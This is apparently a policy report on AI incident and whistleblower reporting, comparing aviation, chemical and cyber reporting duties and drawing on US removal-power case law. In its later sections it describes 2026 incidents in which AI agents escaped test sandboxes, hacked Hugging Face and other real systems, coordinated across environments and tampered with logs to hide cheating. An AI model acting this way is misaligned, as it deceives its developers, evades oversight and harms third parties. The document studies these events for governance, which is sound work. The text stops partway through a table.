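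The appeals court later explained that an agency with a single head was hard to distinguish from two others whose directors the president can already fire at will (Libertarian Guide, *D.C. Circuit Issues Opinion Explaining Stay*).

The office lost trust quickly. Nearly a dozen former officials, lawyers and other experts told Cohen that whistleblowers were going to Congress, the press or inspectors general instead. Tom Devine, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers since the 1970s, said that using the office would be "an act of professional suicide" if Trump's nominee, Paul Ingrassia, took over. The office's spokesman said it did not share these concerns. Cohen gives no count of disclosures before and after the firing, so the evidence for the loss of trust is the views of people who deal with the office.

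Ingrassia did not get the job. The next nominee, Charles Baldis, appeared before a Senate committee in June 2026 with ten others. No senator asked him an individual question, and the committee's senior Democrat said the FBI had not finished his background check, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration faces bipartisan pushback as lawmakers vet a slew of nominees* (2026).

### Can Congress still protect the head of an office?

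In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The court held that these are executive powers, so the people who use them must answer to the president. It overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions.

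The decision was about one commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the leaders of dozens of similar agencies have probably also lost their protection from being removed without cause. On the same day, the court upheld that protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which an AI office would not share.

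The Supreme Court left some room by distinguishing the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as helping Congress make laws. It declined to define the limits of executive power any further.

Congress may therefore have to choose between a strong office and an independent one. If the office could fine OpenAI or order it to withdraw a model, the president could almost certainly fire its head. If it only received disclosures, studied them and informed Congress, its head would have a better chance of staying protected from removal, particularly if the office belonged to the legislative branch. A power to demand documents from a company falls between these two cases, and the courts have not settled whether the head of an office like this could hold it and still be protected.

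Placing the office in the legislative branch would not free it from politics. The president nominates the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to a 15-year term. In late 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, an official in the White House budget office, whose spending freezes the GAO had repeatedly found unlawful. By law, a ten-member commission recommends candidates after a long review, but WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that this review did not take place. A Senate committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 on 1 December, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026).

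Congress could avoid this by choosing the head itself. Its leaders already appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending but doesn't enforce anything. If leaders of both parties had to agree on the head of an AI office, neither party could install a loyalist, but disagreements might leave the post empty for months.

A state could go further. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the US president's powers, so it does not stop California from creating an office with strong powers and a head who is protected from at-will removal, if the state constitution allows it.

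### A possible design

The most promising federal design would separate receiving a warning from acting on it. A small office in the legislative branch would take disclosures from anyone with authorised access to a developer's non-public systems, including contractors and evaluators. It could not punish companies. The Secretary of Commerce, who already answers to the president, could demand documents and order a developer to act.

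Suppose an engineer discovers that an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network, and her company decides to tell nobody. On 1 March she sends the office a short description through a secure website, without giving her name. The staff arrange to receive the transcripts separately, perhaps in person, to keep the most dangerous material out of the general inbox. Some of the staff can read the logs and judge whether the test was sound. If the office adopted the intelligence deadlines, it would decide by 15 March whether the finding was credible.

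It would then send the finding to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have until 22 March to reply. The Secretary could obtain the company's test records and hear its side, so a mistaken or malicious report need not lead to action. The Secretary might reply that real hospitals have better defences than the practice network, or that the department has ordered the company to restrict the model. A full investigation would take longer, but a week is enough to decide whether the danger needs emergency measures.

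On 22 March the office would send the finding, with any reply from the Secretary, to a small bipartisan group of members of Congress. Because the office would deliver the finding directly, the Secretary could not delay it by failing to answer or by disputing a definition. In 2019, by contrast, the official who had to respond to the complaint also controlled its delivery.

The design depends on the Secretary having real powers over developers, which would require a new law. Congress could use its own subpoenas in the meantime, but these are slow if a company fights them. A legislative office may also struggle to get answers from the executive branch. In June 2026, the budget office was refusing to cooperate with at least 14 GAO audits, according to a Democratic senator quoted by Federal News Network. The automatic delivery to Congress would still work in that case, because it does not require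 anyone's cooperation.

Developers might respond to such an office by letting fewer employees see alarming results. This would hamper safety teams, who need to discuss what they find. Requiring developers to report severe findings themselves would reduce the incentive to do this, because they could no longer lawfully keep a result from the government by hiding it from staff.

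## Reporting rules in aviation, chemicals and cybersecurity

A law that makes companies report their own alarming test results would have a precedent in the chemical industry. American chemical companies have had this duty since 1977, and in the early 1990s they handed over thousands of old studies once the government capped the fines for reporting late. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to an agency that has no power to punish them. A 2022 law will require many companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the government had not finished the detailed rule by mid-November 2026.

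| | Aviation | Chemicals | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, voluntarily | Companies, by law | Companies in critical sectors, by law once the rule takes effect |
| Recipient | NASA | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Trigger | A safety incident or hazard | Information that a chemical may present a substantial risk | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment |
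| Deadline | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection | 30 days; at once for emergency contamination | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment |
| Protection | No fine or suspension for some accidental violations | None in the duty itself | Regulators generally cannot use the report against the sender |
| Cost of silence | Loss of the protection | Daily fines | A subpoena, with weaker protection for the answers |

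### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

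The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in spring 1975, but few people used it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that pilots and their organisations distrusted the FAA, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA could also suspend the licence of anyone who admitted a violation.

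The FAA asked NASA to act as an "honest broker" because NASA does aeronautical research but doesn't regulate pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA funds it, and NASA receives the reports.

Each report form in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a detachable strip with the sender's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days. They may telephone the sender with questions before removing identifying details, including the names of people and companies. They then return the strip to the sender as proof of filing and destroy the original report.

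If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it, but cannot order them to do so. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles International Airport responded to an alert by agreeing to enlarge a painted "X" that was hard to see in bad weather.

### The limits of a pilot's protection

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two exceptions. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators. In both cases it leaves the sender's name on the report.

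The FAA may also learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar. It can then record the violation, but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

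A pilot who accidentally enters restricted airspace on 1 June might report it to NASA on 5 June. If the FAA opens a case in July, the pilot can show the strip NASA returned as proof of the report and keep flying. If the FAA records a violation and the pilot makes another mistake two years later, a second report won't prevent a penalty.

The FAA's waiver would need a lot of adjustment for AI. An engineer at a frontier developer has no federal licence to lose and mainly fears being fired, which the waiver does not prevent. A waiver could be more useful to the developer. A regulator could promise not to fine a company for an unintentional violation that it reported within ten days, while keeping the power to punish deliberate ones.

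### What two million reports can and cannot show

The ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. It has now received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

Most aviation reports to NASA no longer come directly from individuals. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimates that airlines forward 107,100 of the roughly 126,000 reports a year from their own reporting programmes. The airline may therefore know who reported a problem even though the FAA doesn't. Employees who don't want to tell their airline can still report to NASA themselves.

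The reports are good for finding hazards such as a badly marked taxiway, but they are a poor measure of how safe flying is. People choose what to report, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that staff do not verify the reports. The number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. Even in a normal year, an increase could mean more hazards or only more willingness to report them.

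The public database has a further bias. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reports that analysts selected an estimated 13% of reports from 2008 to 2011 for publication with their full narratives. The analysts chose subjectively and always included certain severe events, such as near midair collisions. Counting those events in the database would therefore overestimate their share of all reports.

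An AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would have the same biases, and it would receive far fewer reports about dangerous capabilities than the ASRS receives about aviation. If a handful of developers each had two serious findings a year, officials would have too few to look for statistical trends and would have to investigate each one. Near misses involving AI agents could be much more common, since companies run large numbers of agents every day. A confidential system for engineers who notice an agent trying to get around its permissions could therefore work more like the ASRS.

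Anonymity would be harder to preserve in frontier AI than in aviation. When the ASRS began, aviation organisations had NASA remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft. Removing these details works when thousands of similar flights take off every day, but it would not work in an industry with only a handful of developers.

### The chemical industry's duty

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act comes closest to a duty to report evaluation findings. Anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The duty does not apply if they know that the EPA already has the information.

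The law can require a company to report a chemical's danger before anyone has been hurt. A study in which the chemical causes tumours in rats can be enough, even if the company did the study itself and has found no sick workers. Under a 1978 policy statement, which EPA's 1991 reporting guide tells companies to use alongside it, they should not wait for conclusive results before reporting.

Under the policy, both the seriousness of the effect and the likelihood of harm matter. Evidence about exposure matters less when the effect is as serious as cancer or birth defects. EPA originally interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days for most information, and extended this to 30 calendar days in 2003. Companies must report emergency contamination as soon as they know of it.

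The duty can also apply to individual employees who understand the importance of what they know. A company can take over this duty by setting up an internal procedure, but it must tell the employee whether it sent the information to the EPA. If it did not, it must explain why and tell the employee that they have the right to report to the agency directly.

A rule requiring companies to tell employees whether their findings have been passed to the authority would be a useful addition to the AI laws. An engineer who gave her manager a worrying test result would then know whether the authority had it or whether she might need to send it herself.

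The trigger would also close California's largest gap. Under an AI version of section 8(e), a developer that found its unreleased model could break into a hospital's network would probably have to report it within 30 days. But 30 days is slow for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced after six weeks of internal use.

### The studies that arrived in the 1990s

Companies could interpret "substantial risk" for themselves, and the EPA could not easily see the studies they decided not to send. The law at the time allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a study that was one year late could in theory cost a company about $9.1 million. This gave companies that discovered old unreported studies a strong reason not to report them.

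EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) allowed companies to register, search their files and submit what they should have reported earlier. They would pay penalties of $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study, capped at $1 million per company.

Under these terms, a company with 100 late animal studies paid $600,000, and one with 1,000 paid $1 million instead of $6 million. After 167 animal studies, a company paid nothing more for each further study it disclosed, which removed much of the reason to withhold any.

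In April 1991 EPA also changed the agreement so that companies neither admitted nor denied that their submissions showed a violation. This probably mattered because people suing a company for injuries would have wanted to quote an admission.

The usual estimate is that companies submitted more than 10,000 studies. This is strong evidence that the reporting duty had worked badly for 14 years, but it doesn't prove that companies had deliberately hidden dangers. Some had probably misunderstood the standard, and others may have sent studies they never had to report because paying $6,000 was safer than wrongly leaving them out. Still, if even one in ten of the studies should have reached the EPA earlier, the agency had been missing more than 1,000 warnings.

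The programme did not end failures to report. In 1981 DuPont found evidence that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA learned of that evidence two decades later from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million to settle claims that included failing to report what it knew about PFOA. A reporting duty is much weaker when the authority relies on lawsuits to discover violations.

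Under a similar programme for AI, officials could ask developers to search their old test results before a new duty took effect. Because there are so few developers, officials could negotiate with each one and check some of its files. The agreement would also have to bind the government, which the federal request of November 2026 to limit liability does not do.

The comparison is weaker for measuring danger. Toxicologists also argue about which results matter, but they can describe a study by species, dose and number of tumours, and another laboratory can repeat it. The result of an AI test can change with the prompt, the tools available to the model or the computing power allowed for each attempt. The developer may also replace the model before anyone has repeated the test. Congress could copy the words "substantial risk" into an AI law, but the authority would still have to specify which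 tests and scores meet that standard. Otherwise developers could interpret it narrowly, as many chemical companies seem to have done.

### A duty to report cyberattacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) treats companies that report much better than companies that don't. Once the final rule is in force, a covered company will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and send updates as it learns more. It will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

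In return, the act limits what others can do with the report:

- Federal, state and local governments generally may not penalise the company using information they obtained solely from the report.
- Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and nobody can sue the company just for submitting it.
- The report is exempt from public records laws.

Under these limits, a regulator can still penalise the company for poor security if it has other evidence, and patients can still sue a hospital that lost their records. The limits also have an exception for regulators that accept a CISA filing as meeting their own reporting rules. Investigators may use a report to prosecute the hackers.

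If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it can ask for the information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. Information that a company gives under subpoena has weaker protection, and CISA can pass it to regulators or prosecutors if it suggests that the company broke other laws. Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* reports that under the proposed rule CISA could also refer a company that does not respond to officials who can exclude it from government contracts. That could be a serious threat to AI developers that work for the military.

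This combination is worth copying. A developer would know that officials could not build a case on its report alone if it reported a dangerous finding on time, but that it might have to hand over the same information with less protection if it kept the finding secret.

CIRCIA would cover few evaluation findings. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) quotes the requirement that an incident "actually jeopardizes" information or a computer system without lawful authority. A model that breaks into a practice network with its testers' permission does not meet that requirement. The duty to report also falls on the company whose systems are attacked. If a developer's model broke into a real hospital's systems, CIRCIA might require the hospital, but not the developer, to report it. The developer might have to report the theft of its own model weights, because it would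 then be the victim.

CISA can also learn about a cyberattack that the victim has hidden, because customers notice when a service stops working and criminals often publish stolen data to pressure the victim. An alarming AI test result harms no one outside the laboratory, so an AI authority with the same subpoena power would have to rely on employees and evaluators to tell it when to use that power.

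### The rule that keeps slipping

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 but left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA also missed a new target of May 2026, and a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed a series of public meetings until June. More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings.

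CISA missed its September target too and sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October. The review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, most companies can choose whether to report to CISA, unless another law or contract requires it.

Much of the dispute has been about scale. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Companies objected that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents. They also complained about overlapping duties and how much sensitive information they would have to provide (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*,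 2026).

An AI rule for a dozen companies should be easier to write than CIRCIA's, and officials could read every report. But each company would also have more influence over the rule. The FRONTIER Act could face a delay like CIRCIA's, because it would similarly leave important details to an agency, the Commerce Department. AI companies could release several generations of models during a delay that long. Congress could reduce the risk by writing into the statute a basic duty that takes effect on a fixed date, even if the detailed rule is late.

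Cybersecurity has a more developed shared vocabulary than AI testing. In November CISA added questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, to its voluntary form. This helps analysts notice when two companies have reported the same campaign. Developers could use the same catalogue to describe what a model did in a hacking test, but officials could not use it to judge how dangerous the model was overall.

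### Do safe harbours produce more reports?

Aviation's history suggests that promises of leniency encourage reporting, although their effect is hard to isolate. After its own programme failed, the FAA brought in NASA, offered both immunity and anonymity, and persuaded aviation organisations to recommend the new system to their members. Any of these changes could have increased the number of reports.

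Originally, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not reported it. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish this "blanket immunity" because he thought it prevented proper enforcement. The head of a pilots' association called the idea "a return to ignorance". Eisenbraun describes the result as an apparent compromise, and today's waiver protects only the person who reports. The system has grown enormously since then, so the narrower protection was evidently enough to keep many people reporting. Nobody knows what would have happened if the FAA had abolished the protection altogether. NASA predicts a "significant loss of safety data", but it runs the system and may not be impartial.

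Air traffic controllers could report to NASA in confidence but rarely did, sending at most 1,689 reports a year between 2001 and 2011. In late 2009, a separate non-punitive programme, based on an agreement with their union, started sending NASA copies of its reports. It produced 8,474 reports in 2010, according to Rosenkrans. Controllers' share of NASA's total rose from about 1% to about 10%. The programme's local committees investigated reports and tried to resolve the problems, and this visible response may have mattered as much as the protection from punishment.

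A study of aviation staff published by SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, found that a lack of feedback strongly discouraged every group from reporting. Controllers reported relatively often even though they rated their employer poorly for fairness. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a survey of operating-room nurses in China, found that 69.2% of those who had observed a near miss had filed no report. The survey relied on nurses' memories of the previous 12 months and cannot show why they did not report.

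More reporting does not always improve safety. *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems* cites one hospital study that found no link between reporting rates and outcomes such as mortality, and another in which harmful events and near misses declined at one institution. It also notes that a single health centre may receive thousands of reports a year, too many to investigate thoroughly.

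For AI developers, the chemical programme is probably the best evidence, because it involved companies deciding whether to reveal their own test results, and they responded to a financial cost they could calculate in advance. These systems mostly make truthful reporting less damaging to those who report. None of them pays people for reporting, as the SEC does for tips about securities fraud.

A safe harbour should not stop the authority from dealing with the danger. The FAA can still ground a pilot who is found to be incompetent, even if the pilot reported the mistake promptly. Similarly, a developer that reported a model it couldn't control could avoid a fine for reporting late but still have to shut the model down.

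## The 2026 testing incidents under each set of rules

In 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing acted on real systems belonging to other organisations, including Hugging Face, an Australian government portal and the US State Department. OpenAI reported some of its incidents to the European Commission. California officials decided that the best-known one fell below their reporting threshold, and there was no general federal duty to report. If a test had shown only that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have been required to report even less.

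### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected software offline, made changes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out.

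They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received a further alert on 19 July. It connected the alert to the attack and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at roughly ten days. By OpenAI's dates, it was nine days from the start of the intrusion, and eight of those passed before the 19 July alert. A rule requiring prompt notice after detection would therefore have shortened the delay by a day at most. But if the 27 June alert counts as detection, OpenAI had detected the problem two weeks before the intrusion began.

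Other incidents took much longer to become public. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Outside researchers found this activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

At Anthropic, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications through the real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the submissions. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

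The figures for Australia's Medicare portal and Google come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. These figures combine the time before and after detection.

| Incident in 2026 | Event to detection | Detection to notifying the affected party | Detection to telling an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
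| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 8 days from the start, until the alert of 19 July | 1 day | About a week or less for law enforcement. The date of the EU notice is unclear. |
| OpenAI's agents use the German wiki, 11 May–2 July | Unclear. Company leaders knew weeks before the public did. | Unclear | The Commission had a report by 7 September but would not say when it arrived. |
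| OpenAI's agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | 84 days from breach to notification, including any time after detection | Included in the 84 days | The same notice reached a government agency. |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Unclear | Unclear. The case became public in early October. | The affected party was itself a federal department. |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | 72 days, until about 28 September | Roughly a week, until early October | The affected party was itself a police force. |
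| Google's model breaches three companies, May | About four months until Google confirmed the breach | Unclear | Unclear |

In Philadelphia, a 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have informed the police only a few days sooner, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incident. In the Medicare case, the 84-day delay could be due to slow detection, slow notification or both, and the two problems would need different remedies.

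Evidence can also be lost during long delays. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep access logs for 90 days. An agency that heard about a breach after 84 days would have less than a week to save the earliest logs, and a company that heard after four months might have no logs of the breach left.

Three of the affected parties were public bodies, but they heard about the incidents as victims, and none of them supervises AI developers. If the same agents had sent false information to a private company, the developer could have settled the matter with that company without telling any authority.

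These six cases are only some of the known ones. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and its author believes the true number is over 80.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, so only the law's provision on deceiving the developer could apply.

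Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the think tank LawAI, examined each part of that definition in July:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet clear whether they had tried to hide this.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not deception or an attack on a real company.
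- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest to establish. The breach hurt nobody and cost little, a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The evidence on deception became stronger after the hearing. OpenAI's August report found that models had sometimes tampered with their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated. This makes it easier to argue that the models deceived their developer, although the state could still decide that the breach did not show enough catastrophic risk. Snow's conclusion on that point is defensible but not obvious, because agents' attacks on a real company without human direction are some evidence that they could attack a hospital or power grid.

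The exclusion in California's AI law covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far in giving the simpler explanation that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Even if the duty had applied, the state might have learned little from a report. If the deadline was counted from 19 July, the report would have been due by 3 August, and by then OpenAI had published more than the state's short form requires.

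California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since opened an inquiry. Alabama's Attorney General sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These inquiries began after the breach was public, so they are no substitute for a duty to report it to officials.

### What OpenAI told the EU

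OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The breach may not be reportable under the AI Act, partly because the Act's coverage of unreleased models is weak. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part, so the AI Office has a firmer basis for treating the breach as reportable.

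The Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. Counting from the day OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the first report would have been due by 25 July.

The German wiki incident is a harder case. OpenAI filed an incident report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches nor the 15-day deadline for other serious harm clearly applied. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said such reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the planned remedies. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI sent the report, so they cannot judge whether it did so "without undue delay", as the act requires.

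OpenAI did not file a formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may be enough for officials to understand an urgent problem, but it doesn't give them a complete written account to check later.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company can therefore report a doubtful case without conceding that it broke the law, although the Commission may still investigate. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the Commission was investigating lab incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under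 human direction’* (2026), the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and lawyers disagreed about whether the act covered these incidents.

### No general federal duty

In July, no federal rule required OpenAI to report the breach. Even the unfinished rule on cyberattacks would have put any duty to report on Hugging Face, as the victim. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it could choose what to tell them. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded important records, with little success.

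The visa applications drew a stronger response. The Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the statement, found no explanation of how the government would monitor compliance or punish companies that failed to report.

Hoefer thinks the visa case fits the definition of a control incident in October's voluntary federal practices, and the Hugging Face breach seems to fit it even better. A developer that follows the practices would report both. In December, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still listed mandatory incident reporting to Congress as a measure that might win enough votes to pass.

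### What outside investigators could reach

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days at the company's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), they state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

The independent investigation gave the public a much better account of the agents' conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the main findings. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had communicated, and some worked together for days on ways to cheat, including attempts to tamper with logs. This was independent evidence of deception, which California's definition depends on.

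The investigation covered much less of the company's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only the events between 7 and 13 July. Mission Local gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes the warnings in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed them.

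As a result, the public knows a good deal about what the agents did on 11 July but has to rely on OpenAI's own account of why the test continued after 27 June. OpenAI was fairly frank in that account, admitting that early signals could have led to a faster response and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, but it chose what to include.

METR wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR would ask, such as which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower investigation could first establish the basic facts.

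The researchers who exposed the German wiki activity had no agreement with OpenAI. They worked from the wiki's public record and attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. OpenAI could not limit the dates they examined, but they had no access to the company's internal information. Their method works only when agents leave public traces.

Sometimes the evaluator causes the incident. In October, agents that the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs was testing tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how both organisations published reports, although no regulator required them to. SB 53 and the AI Act place their duties on developers, so an evaluator that keeps such an incident secret may violate neither.

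### A biological finding with no incident

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. The model stays in its test environment, deceives nobody and follows the testers' instructions. The table shows what the developer must do.

| Rules | Who must hear, and when | Confidentiality | Penalty for silence | When only an insider's report would reach the authority |
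|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, in a summary of risks from internal use, every three months or on the developer's own schedule. No incident report is due. | Exempt from public records requests; only staff with a need to know have access | Up to $1 million per violation | Staff have only tested the model, or the developer has made no assessment to summarise |
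| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | State offices, in similar summaries on a regular schedule | Illinois restricts sharing outside the agency | In New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | The same cases as in California, except where an Illinois audit finds the result |
| EU, if the developer has signed the Code | The AI Office, by the model's European launch, or up to 15 business days later if it gets an interim report first | Protected by the AI Act's confidentiality rules, with exceptions | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the failure breaches the act | The developer never launches the model in Europe |
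| EU, if the developer has not signed | The AI Office, if it asks, by the deadline in its request | As above | As above, for ignoring or misleading the office | The office doesn't know what to ask for, or the model never launches in Europe |
| Federal | Nobody | No dedicated protection for a voluntary report | None | Always, unless the developer volunteers the result or government testers find it themselves |

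The California row depends on what "internal use" means. Cal OES quotes the duty as covering assessments of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of a model. If 500 employees use the model for research, the developer should report the finding. If only the test team has used it, the developer could argue that testing is not internal use and omit the finding.

The delays could be long even when every duty applies. Suppose the test ends on 10 January 2027, employees start using the model in February, and the developer sends its summary to California on 31 March, 80 days after the test. If the model launches in Europe on 1 June, the AI Office might receive an interim report that day, after 142 days, and the full report on 22 June, after 163 days. Federal biosecurity officials might never be told, because California's sharing clause leaves out these summaries.

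Competing developers might learn of a finding before any government does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement that lets companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about dangerous capabilities, such as biological ones. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement, and it does not replace telling officials who can alert hospitals or companies that make DNA.

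An employee in a safety role could report the finding sooner under California's whistleblower protections. These do not cover contractors or outside evaluators, so in some cases the authority would depend on someone willing to risk their job to report it.

### What GovAI would change

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. They would close many of the gaps that the 2026 incidents exposed but few of the gaps in the biological case.

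| GovAI's recommendation | The 2026 incidents | The biological finding |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach could reach an authority | No change, because nothing nearly went wrong |
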